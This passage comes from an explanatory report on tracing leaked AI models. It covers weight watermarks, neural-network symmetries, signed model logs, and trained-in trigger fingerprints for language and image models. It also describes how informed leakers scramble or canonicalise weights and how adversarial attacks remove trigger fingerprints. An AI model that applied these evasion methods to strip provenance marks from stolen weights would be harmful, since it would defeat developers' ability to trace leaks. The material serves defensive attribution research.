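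A developer can also choose a code that withstands pruning. *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model* (Kuribayashi, Yasui and Malik, 2023) writes each 1 as a large weight and each 0 as a small one. Pruning normally removes the smallest weights first, and a removed weight still reads as 0. The number of 1s is fixed in advance, so the developer knows how many large weights to look for when reading the code. A codeword of 100 weights with exactly ten 1s can carry 43 bits, and pruning causes no errors as long as it removes less than 90% of the weights.

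Survival rates mean little unless the researchers also test wrong keys. Zhang and colleagues accept a match when at least 24 of the 32 bits agree. Under this rule, an older scheme, ELLMark, accepted 88% of wrong keys, so its seemingly good recovery rates are almost worthless as evidence. LineageMark accepted one wrong key in 200 attempts.

A threshold of 24 matching bits out of 32 is too low for tracing. A random 32-bit string has about a 1 in 286 chance of matching in at least 24 places, so a register of 1,000 innocent recipients would produce three or four false matches. Requiring 29 matching bits would cut the chance to about 1 in 780,000 per recipient and still allow for the three errors that quantisation to four bits caused. A longer string would be safer, and Zhang and colleagues recovered a 512-bit mark without errors in a separate capacity test.

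### Getting hold of the leaked weights

All of these methods require the leaked weights themselves. After a public leak like that of LLaMA, which appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, the developer can download the file and run the test in private.

Tracing a stolen model is much harder when a company keeps it on its own servers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the developer could obtain the weights through a court order or buy a copy on the grey market. However, a court is unlikely to order disclosure on suspicion alone, and there may be no copy for sale. Liu and colleagues also propose querying the service first and using the answers as preliminary evidence.

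Even a court order would not help if the company had used the stolen model's answers to train a new model from scratch, because the new model's weights would never have contained the pattern. Liu and colleagues assume that leakers cannot afford to do this on a large scale, which is reasonable for an individual who uploads a file but less so for a well-funded competitor.

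## How can many distinct copies be made without changing the model's behaviour?

Adding a pattern to the weights, or training a codeword into them, changes a model's outputs at least slightly. But neural networks have symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the outputs the same, up to rounding. A developer can use these to make a practically unlimited number of distinct copies, but recipients can use the same symmetries to erase the fingerprint.

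### Two hidden neurons

Consider a tiny network that takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and passes them through two hidden neurons:

*y* = 3 × max(0, 2*a* − *b*) + 5 × max(0, *a* + 4*b*)

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and then applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. The network multiplies the neurons' values by 3 and 5 and adds the products. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the neurons give 5 and 7, and the output is 15 + 35 = 50.

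The developer can swap the two neurons, along with their weights, without changing the output, because the order of addition does not matter. The developer can also double the weights going into a neuron and halve the weight coming out. Any positive factor *c* works in place of 2, because max(0, *cz*) = *c* × max(0, *z*).

| Copy | First neuron: in | First neuron: out | Second neuron: in | Second neuron: out | Output for *a* = 3, *b* = 1 |
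|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3 | 1, 4 | 5 | 50 |
| Reordered | 1, 4 | 5 | 2, −1 | 3 | 50 |
| Rescaled | 4, −2 | 1.5 | 1, 4 | 5 | 50 |

The three copies also agree on every other input. The order of the neurons can encode one bit of a codeword, and the scaling factors can encode more. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the symmetries of many kinds of network in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* and point out that large networks inherit the symmetries of their parts.

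### The same freedom in a language model

Most language models are transformers. They alternate between feed-forward layers, which resemble the network above, and attention layers, which combine information from different words. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) used the symmetries of Meta's LLaMA models to give each recipient a different copy.

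A model's symmetries depend on its design. *LLaMA* (2023) replaces ReLU with SwiGLU, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through a curved function, and multiplies the results. Rescaling the sum that passes through the curved function would change the model's output, but the developer can still double the other sum and halve the unit's outgoing weights. The developer can also reorder the hidden units, as before.

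An attention layer adds up the contributions of several heads that work in parallel, so the order of the heads does not matter. Inside a head, the model gives each word a "query" vector and a "key" vector. It compares two words by taking the dot product of one word's query with the other's key. Rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves this product unchanged. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. After a quarter turn they become (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the product is still 5.

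LLaMA restricts this freedom because it uses rotary embeddings, which encode a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key, each pair at its own speed. An extra rotation within a pair doesn't interfere with the position signal, but one that mixed two pairs would. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that such models typically allow one rotation and one scaling factor per pair.

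A head also has "value" weights, which determine what information it takes from each word, and output weights, which pass the result on. The developer can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between these two steps, and the two cancel out. In a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, where a head works with 128 numbers, the matrix has 16,384 entries that the developer can choose freely.

Finally, the developer can reorder the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, as long as every layer's weights are reordered to match. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that in models with LLaMA's type of normalisation, the developer can also flip the sign of each number in this list independently.

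### Plenty of room, but little security

One feed-forward layer of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model has 11,008 hidden units, according to the default configuration in Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation. These units can stand in 11,008! different orders (11,008 × 11,007 × … × 1). The number of bits this can encode is

log₂(11,008!) ≈ 132,000

The model has 32 such layers, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that a developer can reorder each one independently. Together, their orderings can encode about 4.2 million bits. The order of the 32 heads in one attention layer can encode only about 118 bits.

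Fernandez and colleagues used a tiny fraction of the possible reorderings. They chose 256 in advance for each block of the model, so applying one of them encoded one byte. With two such choices per layer, the 7-billion-weight model carried 64 bytes. To read a byte, they applied all 256 reorderings to the original weights and picked the result closest to the leaked ones.

This makes the mark very robust to ordinary processing, because small changes to the weights rarely make one neuron look like another. Fernandez and colleagues read every byte correctly after removing half of the weights, and also after fine-tuning, though they tested fine-tuning on only one marked model. After quantisation to three bits per weight, they read 72% of the bytes correctly with a fast method that sampled 100 rows of each matrix, and all of them with a full reading. Even 72% is far more than the developer needs,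 because an unrelated 64-byte string has only about a 1 in 5 billion chance of matching a given recipient's in eight or more places.

However, none of this helps against a recipient who knows the method. Suppose the bank puts the hidden units of its copy into a random order before leaking it. Every order is then equally likely, whichever copy the bank started from, so no test based on the order can do better than guessing. A leaker could also put the model into a standard form, for instance by scaling each unit's weights to a fixed size and sorting the units by their first weight. Doing this for every symmetry would make all the recipients' copies nearly identical without making the model work any less well.

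Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that combining several symmetries helps, because a leaker who scrambles one leaves the marks in the others. However, this protects only against leakers who don't know all the symmetries, and *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) now lists them block by block.

An informed leaker who converts the weights to a standard form seems able to remove any mark that leaves the outputs exactly unchanged. If the list of symmetries is complete, as Wang and Wang prove for attention layers under certain technical conditions, then any mark that survives this conversion must change the model's behaviour, if only imperceptibly.

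Guo and colleagues accept such a change. They tie their mark in the embedding layer to a product of query and key weights that does not change when the weights are reordered or rescaled. Before reading the mark, they use the original model to restore the order of the embedding layer.

A developer who uses an added pattern can likewise undo the leaker's rearrangement first, as Pagnotta and colleagues do by comparing neurons. Sweeney runs the same text through both models and pairs the numbers that rise and fall together. The matching must allow for flipped signs, because a flipped number falls when its counterpart rises. In tests on models with seven and eight billion weights, matching found all of the correct pairs when it allowed for flipped signs, but only about half when it did not.

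Symmetry marks still help against careless leakers, such as an employee who uploads the file unchanged. They can also interfere with collusion, because averaging two differently ordered copies mixes unrelated neurons. The DeepDIST scheme uses this effect.

### How equal are equivalent copies?

Computers round numbers, so copies that are mathematically identical can still give slightly different outputs. Reordering keeps every weight's value but changes the order in which the computer adds up the results, and each addition involves rounding. Rotations and most rescalings also produce new weights that the computer has to round before storing. Doubling and halving are exceptions because they normally need no rounding in the usual number formats.

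Sweeney found that, in 32-bit arithmetic, relabelled copies of seven models differed by at most 0.00013 in the raw scores a model uses to choose its next token (a word or part of a word). Fernandez and colleagues found larger effects with weights stored in 16 bits. A single type of transformation changed the model's top choice of token in about 0.2% of cases, and all the types combined changed it in 1.77%.

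These rates are low, but a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a single change could make the rest of the answer diverge. If each token had an independent 0.2% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change. This divergence does not mean that either copy is worse. The same file can also give different answers on different hardware, so the developer should first measure the unmarked model's variation as a baseline.

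The 2026 neural network watermarking specification from MPAI, a standards organisation, offers a simple measure of a mark's effect on performance:

Impact = |*P*unmarked − *P*marked| / *P*unmarked × 100

Here *P* is a score on the model's normal task. The specification also covers robustness and the computation required. IEEE (2026), the engineering association, has adopted version 1 of MPAI's evaluation methods as a standard. MPAI applied these methods to three marking techniques. When it overwrote 64 weights of an image classifier at the start of training, the error rate did not change. Overwriting 16,144 weights of a smaller classifier late in training changed the error rate by 175%, which must mean it nearly tripled.

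The formula has drawbacks as a test of equivalence. It does not show whether the score rose or fell, and two copies can have the same score while getting different questions right. MPAI's tests also cover only five image networks, so a developer would have to choose suitable tasks and thresholds for language models.

Benchmark scores for language models can be similarly uninformative. Guo and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on ten benchmarks before and after marking. The original averaged 65.56, and the multi-user copies averaged between 65.56 and 66.06. On one benchmark, CB, the score fell from 62.5 to 58.9 in one version, a difference of two questions on CB's usual 56-question test set. Such results rule out serious damage but cannot show that the copies behave alike.

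Comparing the outputs directly is more sensitive. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the original model assigns token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the copy assigns it *q*(*t*), their divergence is

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) ln(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

*D* is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the original gives two candidate words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the copy gives them 58% and 42%. Both models prefer the same word, so counting changed top choices would miss the difference, but *D* is about 0.0008. The developer can average *D* over many texts and look for passages where it is unusually high.

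A mark might weaken a model's training to refuse dangerous requests while barely changing its average results on ordinary text. Fernandez and colleagues measured changed predictions only on Wikipedia text, and none of Guo and colleagues' ten benchmarks tests refusals. A developer should therefore give each copy and the original the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones that look suspicious, and compare which requests they refuse. If a copy's decisions match the original's on all of 300 requests, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of decisions on similar requests would change.

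Developers should also run these tests on quantised copies, because quantisation can make a harmless difference between copies affect their behaviour. A common 4-bit format gives each run of 128 weights its own scale, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for the other 127. Reordering hidden units changes which outgoing weights share a scale. Rotations can have a larger effect because they can spread a large value over many positions. *GaugeQuant* (2026) searches for rotations that make a model easier to quantise. A developer who picks rotations at random for fingerprinting may give some recipients copies that quantise better than others.

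### The price of each copy

Fernandez and colleagues timed their transformations on two ordinary processors, without specialised AI chips. For a model with 70 billion weights, reordering took 37 seconds, rescaling 18 and rotating 106, less than three minutes in total. Adding a pattern takes less time than copying the file.

Replacing a few vectors also changes very little of the model file. *VertMark* (2026) overwrites the vector for a chosen trigger word with a rescaled, slightly noisy version of another word's. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each participant in federated learning its own mark in the embedding layer. In a model that represents each word with 8,192 numbers, replacing ten vectors changes about 160 kilobytes of a 140-gigabyte file.

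Fine-tuning each copy separately takes the most computation. Zhang and colleagues' CLMTracing paper cites the computation needed by earlier black-box methods as an obstacle to marking one copy per user. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. For a 70-billion-weight model, one round of fine-tuning on a million tokens would take 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 18 minutes on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Making copies for 1,000 recipients would take about 290 chip-hours, which a large developer could easily afford. With 100 million tokens per copy, the total would be about 29,000 chip-hours.

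MPAI's figures show a similar ranking on a small scale. Overwriting weights added nothing to the training time, Uchida and colleagues' training penalty added about 17%, and training on trigger images added about 63%. These percentages apply to marking a model during training, so they do not measure how long it takes to mark a finished model again for each recipient.

| Method | Work per copy (70 billion weights) | Effect on outputs | Testing needed |
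|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering, rescaling and rotating | Under three minutes on ordinary processors | Rounding differences only | Short numerical check, plus tests after quantisation |
| Added pattern | One addition per marked weight | Usually very small | Sample of copies in full, short check on the rest |
| Replaced vectors | Thousands of numbers overwritten | Mostly limited to texts with the affected words | Tests with those words |
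| Separate fine-tuning | Minutes to many hours on AI chips | Differs from copy to copy | Full tests of every copy |

Testing the copies may well cost more than marking them. The developer can prove mathematically that a reordered copy is equivalent to the original, and then only has to check that the software worked. There is no such guarantee for fine-tuned copies, so each one is in effect a new model that needs its own safety tests.

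Storage is easier to deal with, because the developer can keep one original and a short secret key per recipient, and generate each copy on delivery. A thousand 32-byte keys take up only 32 kilobytes. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, so storing 1,000 copies would take 140 terabytes and cost roughly $3,000 a month at typical cloud prices. Each stored copy would also be another file for somebody to steal. The developer should record a checksum of each delivered file, because a later version of the software might round differently and fail to reproduce the file exactly.

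The developer could also borrow the A/B method from video streaming, storing two differently ordered versions of each feed-forward layer and choosing one of the two for each recipient. The stored versions would take up less than 280 gigabytes, and a model with 80 layers could have 2⁸⁰ different copies. But recipients who compared their copies could swap layers as easily as the developer can.

### When every recipient has a different file

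Identical files are easier to distribute because a delivery network can keep one copy near many customers, and a company with several offices can download the model once. Reordering changes almost the whole file, so distributors can no longer share one stored copy between recipients. Replacing a few vectors reduces this problem because the rest of the file stays the same.

If a developer also distributes quantised versions, so that each of 1,000 recipients can get the model in five formats, it has 5,000 files to mark and check. The simplest approach is to mark the full-precision model and then convert it, but the developer still has to check that each conversion preserved the fingerprint and the model's behaviour.

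Researchers often refer to parts of a model by number, but these numbers may not match between copies. Sweeney gives the example of two equivalent models in which part 17 of one corresponds to the negative of part 203 in the other. If a laboratory published a finding about part 17, colleagues with another copy would look at the wrong part. In Sweeney's tests, none of the ten most important positions in a model were still among the top ten after relabelling.

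The same problem affects adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train for a task and share separately from the model. Sweeney took an adapter that classified film reviews with 94.5% accuracy and moved it to a relabelled copy. It scored 94.4% after a full conversion. When the conversion accounted for the new order but not the flipped signs, the adapter scored 52.3%, no better than the model without it.

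The developer could convert adapters and findings for recipients, but giving them the conversion key would show them how to remove the mark. An added pattern is probably better for research laboratories because it leaves every neuron in the same position.

### Signed models and public logs

Recipients also have a security reason to want identical files. Someone who tampers with a model can plant hidden behaviour that is very hard to find by looking at the weights. Developers therefore publish checksums, short strings computed from a file, which change if even one bit of the file does. They can also sign a model cryptographically, which proves who released it.

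A format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) lists the checksums of all of a model's files and covers the list with one signature. NVIDIA signs models in this format before publishing them in its catalogue. The signer can also record each signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this helps a company notice if a rogue insider releases a model in its name. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how users can check a downloaded model against the log.

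Google, which helped to develop the signing software, says the log rules out "split-view attacks", so that "any user would get the exact same model". Per-recipient fingerprinting deliberately creates a split view, because each recipient gets a different copy. The log would reveal this but not prevent it. A developer could sign 1,000 copies, but anyone could then see 1,000 entries, and a recipient could not tell a harmless fingerprint from a backdoor meant only for them.

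The conflict hardly arises for models that anyone can download, because there is one public file and no recipient to trace. It matters when a developer gives weights to a limited group who do not fully trust the developer or who need to know that they are all studying the same model.

The simplest compromise is to sign each copy and send the signature only to its recipient. This protects the file against tampering in transit, but does not show that other recipients got an equivalent model. Sharif has proposed an internet specification for signing full-precision and quantised weights and binding signing keys to particular instances of a model. It could provide a format for these signatures, but it would not prove equivalence either.

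An independent auditor could check that each recipient's copy differs from the original model only by its fingerprint. The developer would publish the checksum of the unmarked model and give the auditor its weights and the recipients' keys. If the developer had only reordered neurons, the auditor could restore their order and should get the published checksum, because reordering involves no rounding. For other marks, the auditor could regenerate the copy from the original and the key, then compare it with the delivered file. The auditor would also have to confirm that the marking method itself was harmless. Recipients would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and the auditor would hold secrets very useful to a leaker.

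The developer could also combine the checksums of all 1,000 copies into a single value and publish only that. Each recipient could then use about ten additional checksums to verify that their copy was included, without learning who the other recipients were. If the value was published before any leak, the developer could not add or alter a copy afterwards without detection.

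## How can a leaked model be traced when it can only be queried?

A company that runs a stolen model on its own servers can keep the developer from inspecting the weights. The developer can still query the service like any other customer, and the answers may reveal which recipient's copy the company is running. This works only if the developer trained secret question-and-answer pairs into each copy before handing it over.

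### Training in a secret answer

Suppose the developer wants the bank's copy to answer the trigger "Q7 harbour violet" with the word "lantern". An unmarked model might give that answer a probability of one in a million. The developer trains the copy on the pair, changing its weights to reduce

Loss = −ln *p*(answer | trigger)

The loss is about 13.8 when the probability is one in a million and 0.01 when it is 99%. Training on triggers alone could damage the model, so developers usually mix in ordinary examples, limit how much the weights can change, or both.

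To read the fingerprint, the developer sends triggers to the suspect service and compares the answers with the register. The number of queries needed depends mainly on whether recipients have separate triggers or share them.

### Queries for 1,000 recipients

With separate triggers, each copy gives secret answers only to its own recipient's triggers. The developer does not know whose copy leaked, so they have to try the triggers of each recipient in the register. With 1,000 recipients and one trigger each, that takes up to 1,000 queries, or about 500 on average if the developer stops at the first match. Giving each recipient ten triggers, in case some stop working, raises the maximum to 10,000.

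With shared triggers, the developer asks every copy the same questions, but each copy gives its own set of answers. If each trigger has two possible answers, ten triggers allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough for 1,000 recipients. If each recipient's copy answers with a unique string, one query is enough.

| Design | Queries if every trigger works | Queries with spare triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate triggers | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10,000, with ten per recipient |
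| Shared triggers, two possible answers | 10 | 30, with 30-bit codewords |
| Shared triggers, a unique string per recipient | 1 | Up to 10, with ten triggers |

Information theory explains the differences. Picking one recipient out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. If a trigger's possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, a query yields on average

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits

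Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely recipients takes about ten bits of information. A trigger that splits the recipients in half yields one bit, and a trigger that produces a different answer for each recipient yields all ten. A trigger unique to one recipient yields only about 0.011 bits on average, because 999 times out of 1,000 it rules out only that recipient.

These figures are the best case. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Uniqueness of Neural Networks Fingerprints with Informative Triggers*, point out that many models can be hard to tell apart with a limited number of queries. In presenting the work, they argue that researchers have overestimated the value of each trigger. Answers are often unevenly distributed. If 90% of copies give the same answer to a two-way trigger, it yields only 0.47 bits. Triggers can also overlap, and if two always get matching answers,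 the second adds no information.

Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore choose triggers one at a time, always picking the one that adds the most information to the earlier answers. They report that this makes tracing more accurate for the same number of queries and can be added to any existing fingerprinting scheme. They also derive a minimum number of triggers needed for tracing.

Errors also raise the minimum number of queries. If later changes to the model flip 10% of two-way answers at random, each query yields at most 0.53 bits. Reliably identifying one recipient among 1,000 then takes at least 19 queries instead of 10, and practical schemes need more.

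Sending 10,000 short queries costs little, but a service may notice or block them. The CLMTracing paper by Zhang and colleagues notes that some earlier schemes needed thousands of queries, which an operator could stop by limiting queries per IP address.

The two designs also differ in what happens when a trigger becomes known. If an operator learns a shared trigger and blocks it, the developer can no longer rely on it for any copy. Separate triggers limit the damage when one recipient's set becomes known, but searching the whole register exposes every recipient's triggers to the suspect. A developer can reduce this exposure by first sending a trigger that works in every copy and searching the register only if the model is theirs.

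### Thirty images, thirty bits

A company that puts an image classifier on customers' phones may need thousands of distinct copies, so each has to take little work to make. *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications* (Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens, 2024) proposes a shared-trigger method for this situation.

The developer divides the classifier's categories into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For a standard set of small photographs, the groups are vehicles and animals. To make a trigger, the developer blends one image from each group, say a truck and a frog, and adjusts the pixels until the classifier gives both categories high scores and all others low ones. The blended image then lies close to the boundary between "truck" and "frog", so a slight change to the weights can change which of the two labels the classifier outputs.

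The developer does this once, for 30 images. Each recipient's copy then gets a short round of training so that its answer for each image is either a vehicle or an animal, according to that recipient's codeword. There are 2³⁰ possible codewords, or about a billion. To read a copy's codeword, the developer submits the 30 images and notes whether each answer is a vehicle or an animal.

| Images | Accuracy before marking | Accuracy after marking | Time per copy | Wrong bits after fine-tuning |
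|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 98.6% | 2 seconds | At most 2 of 30 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 91.8% | 8 seconds | At most 2 of 30 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 79.5% | 77.5% | 47 seconds | At most 3 of 30 |

Marking 1,000 copies of the ImageNet classifier at 47 seconds each would take about 13 hours. An earlier method, Blackmarks, typically reduced accuracy by only about 0.1%, but marking one model took 2% to 8% of the time needed to train it from scratch. A loss of two percentage points is a serious drawback for a product that competes on accuracy.

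Fine-tuning can flip bits in a codeword, so the method may not reliably trace a billion users even though it has a billion codewords. Leroux and colleagues repeated their robustness tests 15 times but did not try to find one leaker among thousands. Suppose a developer has given 1,000 recipients random 30-bit codewords. If fine-tuning flips three bits, there is about a 1 in 240 chance that some innocent recipient's codeword fits the model's answers at least as well as the guilty one's. But when Leroux and colleagues reset the last layer of the ImageNet classifier and trained the whole model again, up to ten bits were wrong. With ten errors, about 49 innocent recipients would fit at least as well as the guilty one.

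These errors are dangerous because the classifier still returns a 0 or a 1 for a damaged trigger, and nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong. Leroux and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to the codewords, which requires more triggers and more queries.

### A different nonsense word for each user

CLMTracing avoids this problem by using answers that an unmarked model would almost never give. Zhang and colleagues build each trigger from random capital letters, digits, lower-case letters, punctuation and spaces, in that order, followed by a fixed instruction. In their main tests, the answer was a ten-letter nonsense word, "giwhabbfne". Another user's copy would answer the same triggers with a different word.

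A model trained only on such pairs might learn to give the secret word in response to any gibberish. Zhang and colleagues therefore also train it on 10 to 25 random strings that don't follow the pattern, paired with the model's normal answers, and on 50 ordinary programming examples. The marked models never gave the secret word in response to nonsense strings that lacked the pattern or to the instruction alone. In an older scheme, nonsense strings triggered the secret answer at least 98% of the time, so a curious operator could easily have discovered it.

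The training changes only 300 to 450 weights in each layer and uses fewer than 100 examples per copy, compared with at least 206,089 for CodeMark, an earlier scheme for code-writing models. If the examples average 300 tokens, one pass through them takes about three seconds for a model with seven billion weights on the AI chip assumed in the earlier cost estimates. Training 1,000 copies would be affordable even with many passes.

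Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three code-writing models: Phi-1, with 1.3 billion weights, and StarCoder2 and CodeLlama, with seven billion each. All the triggers worked in the unaltered copies. After fine-tuning on either of two programming datasets, between 50% and 100% of them still worked, depending on the model, the dataset and the rule for choosing which weights to change. If five of ten triggers had failed, the developer would need at most six queries to find a working one.

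The more durable marks sometimes reduced performance. Choosing weights for durability kept 80% to 90% of the triggers working in StarCoder2 after fine-tuning, compared with 50% to 70% when the weights were chosen at random. But on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, the durable mark lowered the model's first-attempt success rate from 37.4% to 33.5%, while a mark in randomly chosen weights raised it to 39.3%. On the other two models, the durable mark lowered this rate by no more than one percentage point.

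Zhang and colleagues did not create and trace a large number of copies, so the number of users CLMTracing can support is an extrapolation. They showed that answers of five, ten and fifteen letters all work, and five lower-case letters alone allow about 11.9 million different words. Accidental matches should be rare even with many users, since an unmarked model is unlikely to produce any particular nonsense word. Zhang and colleagues warn that CLMTracing may not withstand model merging.

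### Thousands of ordinary sentences

Random strings look suspicious, so an operator might filter them out. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses triggers that look like ordinary English. To make each trigger, a language model writes a sentence starting with one of the 10,000 most common English words, and the first 16 tokens become the trigger.

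The answer is hard to choose. Training a model to follow a normal sentence with a random word requires large changes to its weights, and doing this for many sentences reduces its performance. But the most natural continuation can't serve as a fingerprint, because unmarked models would give it too.

Nasery and colleagues choose an answer in between. They rank all possible next tokens by the original model's probability and set aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability. They then choose the answer at random from the next three tokens. One of their triggers is about documentation that people often overlook "until the", and its secret continuation begins with "final stages". This makes sense, but the model would not normally write it. The original model gave the chosen tokens an average probability of 1.4%.

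They also keep the marked model close to the original. After each training step, they replace the new weights with a mixture of 25% new and 75% original weights. A quarter of the training data is ordinary text generated by the original model.

Nasery and colleagues used this method to put 24,576 triggers into Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, with little loss of performance on six standard benchmarks. They report that this is about 100 times as many triggers as earlier schemes allowed. Three other models, from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, lost about 5% of their original benchmark scores when marked, a loss that some customers would notice.

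Most of the triggers survived ordinary fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on two passes through Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers. About 97% of the triggers still worked in a model with 1,024 of them, and over 60%, or about 4,900, still worked in a model with 8,192. Longer fine-tuning destroyed more triggers, although the losses slowed as the amount of data grew. Training on mathematics problems did less damage than training on Alpaca, perhaps because the problems resemble the triggers less.

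Services often add hidden instructions to their customers' queries, such as telling the model to be polite. In one test, this alone reduced the share of working triggers from 99% to 55%. When Nasery and colleagues included a variety of such instructions in the marking process, the share rose back above 98%.

Because the answers are sensible words, an unmarked model will occasionally give one by chance. Nasery and colleagues derive a limit on this risk. If the developer sends *M* triggers, chose each answer from *k* candidates and requires at least *m* matches, then

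False match probability ≤ exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With 100 triggers, three candidates per answer and a requirement of 60 matches, the chance of wrongly flagging an unmarked model is at most about 1 in 1.5 million. This limit assumes that the developer keeps the random choices secret. The true risk is probably much lower, since most of the unmarked models tested gave most of the secret answers a probability of less than 10%.

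A large supply of triggers also helps when an operator records incoming queries. Nasery and colleagues recommend assuming that every trigger becomes public once the developer has used it. With 24,576 triggers and 100 per investigation, the developer could investigate 245 times without reusing a trigger.

### Giving each recipient a random subset

If every copy has the same triggers, they identify the model but not the recipient who leaked it. Nasery and colleagues propose tracing leaks by putting a different random subset of the triggers into each copy. The developer sends the whole set to the suspect service, gives each recipient one point for every working trigger that was in their copy, and accuses whoever has the most points.

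Suppose there are 98 triggers, and each has a 50% chance of going into any given copy. The leaked copy responds to about 49 of them, and each recipient's score is the number of those 49 that were put in their copy. The guilty recipient scores 49, while an innocent recipient scores about 25. If fine-tuning destroys 40% of the triggers, the guilty recipient still scores about 29, and the chance that any of 999 innocent recipients scores as high is about 1 in 540,000.

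This is much safer than the 30 images, partly because there are more triggers and partly because fine-tuning can destroy a secret answer but will rarely create one by accident. A trigger that works is therefore strong evidence of a match, while one that fails is only weak evidence against it.

Recipients who work together are harder to trace. If two of them compare their copies' answers, they can hide a trigger that only one copy contains, but they will not notice one that both contain. The developer therefore needs enough triggers that every group of colluders has some in common. A proof by Nasery and colleagues lets the developer calculate how many triggers are enough to name a guilty recipient among 1,000 with 99% probability.

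| Recipients working together | Chance that a copy contains a given trigger | Triggers that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 98 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | About 1,560 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | About 31,600 |

The last figure is more than the 24,576 triggers that Nasery and colleagues put into one model, and the calculation assumes that no triggers stop working. But the guarantee is cautious, so fewer triggers may be enough in practice. Nasery and colleagues also examined groups of up to three colluders among 2,048 copies and found that more triggers made tracing more reliable. They do not state whether they trained 2,048 real models or simulated the answers. Other schemes, such as BlackCATT, also combine triggers with protection against collusion.

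### When the operator fights back

Fine-tuning on Alpaca represents an operator who isn't trying to remove the mark. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes for language models against an operator who is trying to remove it. This operator has the weights, controls the service and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret triggers and has no other model of similar quality to answer customers with.

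The attacks made every trigger fail in eight of the ten schemes. For EditMF, 94% of the checks failed, and for DSWatermark, 65% did. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes all ten schemes as completely bypassed. The models remained useful for ordinary customers, as measured by tests of instruction-following, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

One of the eight schemes was the method that put 24,576 triggers into Llama. Three of its designers, including Nasery, also worked on the study that defeated it. The ten schemes tested did not include CLMTracing, but they did include the older scheme it builds on, and the study's attacks on that scheme also succeeded every time.

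A large number of triggers therefore helps only if an attack leaves some of them working. If 94% of the checks fail, a developer who sends 100 triggers can still expect about six to work, which could be enough to identify a recipient when accidental matches are very rare.

Such attacks mainly raise the miss rate. When a nonsense word or an unusual continuation does not appear, the developer cannot tell whether the service is innocent or its operator has hidden the fingerprint, and so has no reason to accuse anyone. Two-way answers also carry the risk that interference produces another recipient's codeword.

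Triggers therefore work best for catching operators who do not know about the fingerprint or do not bother to hide it. A developer who expects more determined opponents could also put a white-box mark in every copy, in case the weights become available later.

### Identifying the copy from its output

Triggers require a service that the developer can query. For image generators, the developer can instead trace a copy from a single picture found online. WOUAF, a method for text-to-image models, changes the weights of each user's copy so that every image it generates contains that user's identifier.

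Such models first create a compressed representation of an image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. WOUAF adjusts the decoder's weights according to the user's codeword. The adjustments leave a pattern in the pixels that people do not notice, and the developer trains a separate network to read the codeword from it. Because the mark comes from the weights, a user cannot disable it by deleting a watermarking step from the software.

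*Scalable Dual Fingerprinting for Hierarchical Attribution of Text-to-Image Models* (Fei et al., 2025) presents a related method that uses two fingerprints, so that a developer can control both who receives a model and what people generate with it. In tests on several image-generation and editing tasks, the developer could read both fingerprints with more than 99.9% accuracy. Fei and colleagues also report that the fingerprints are robust to changes to the images and the model's weights.

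With this approach, the operator has no suspicious queries to detect, because the developer only needs images that the service has already produced. But an image with the bank's identifier is not enough to show a leak, since the bank may have made and published it legitimately. The developer also has to show that the image came from somebody who should not have had the bank's copy of the model, for example by buying the image from a competitor's service.

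## How are leaks traced among the participants in federated learning?

A developer who licenses a finished model marks each copy once, before delivering it. In federated learning, participants receive a new copy after every round of training, often dozens or hundreds of times, and train it further each time. The mark therefore has to survive training, or someone has to keep reinserting it.

### One round of training

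Suppose ten hospitals train a model to recognise tumours without sharing their patients' scans. A central server sends the current model to all ten. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans and returns the result. The server averages the ten results, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

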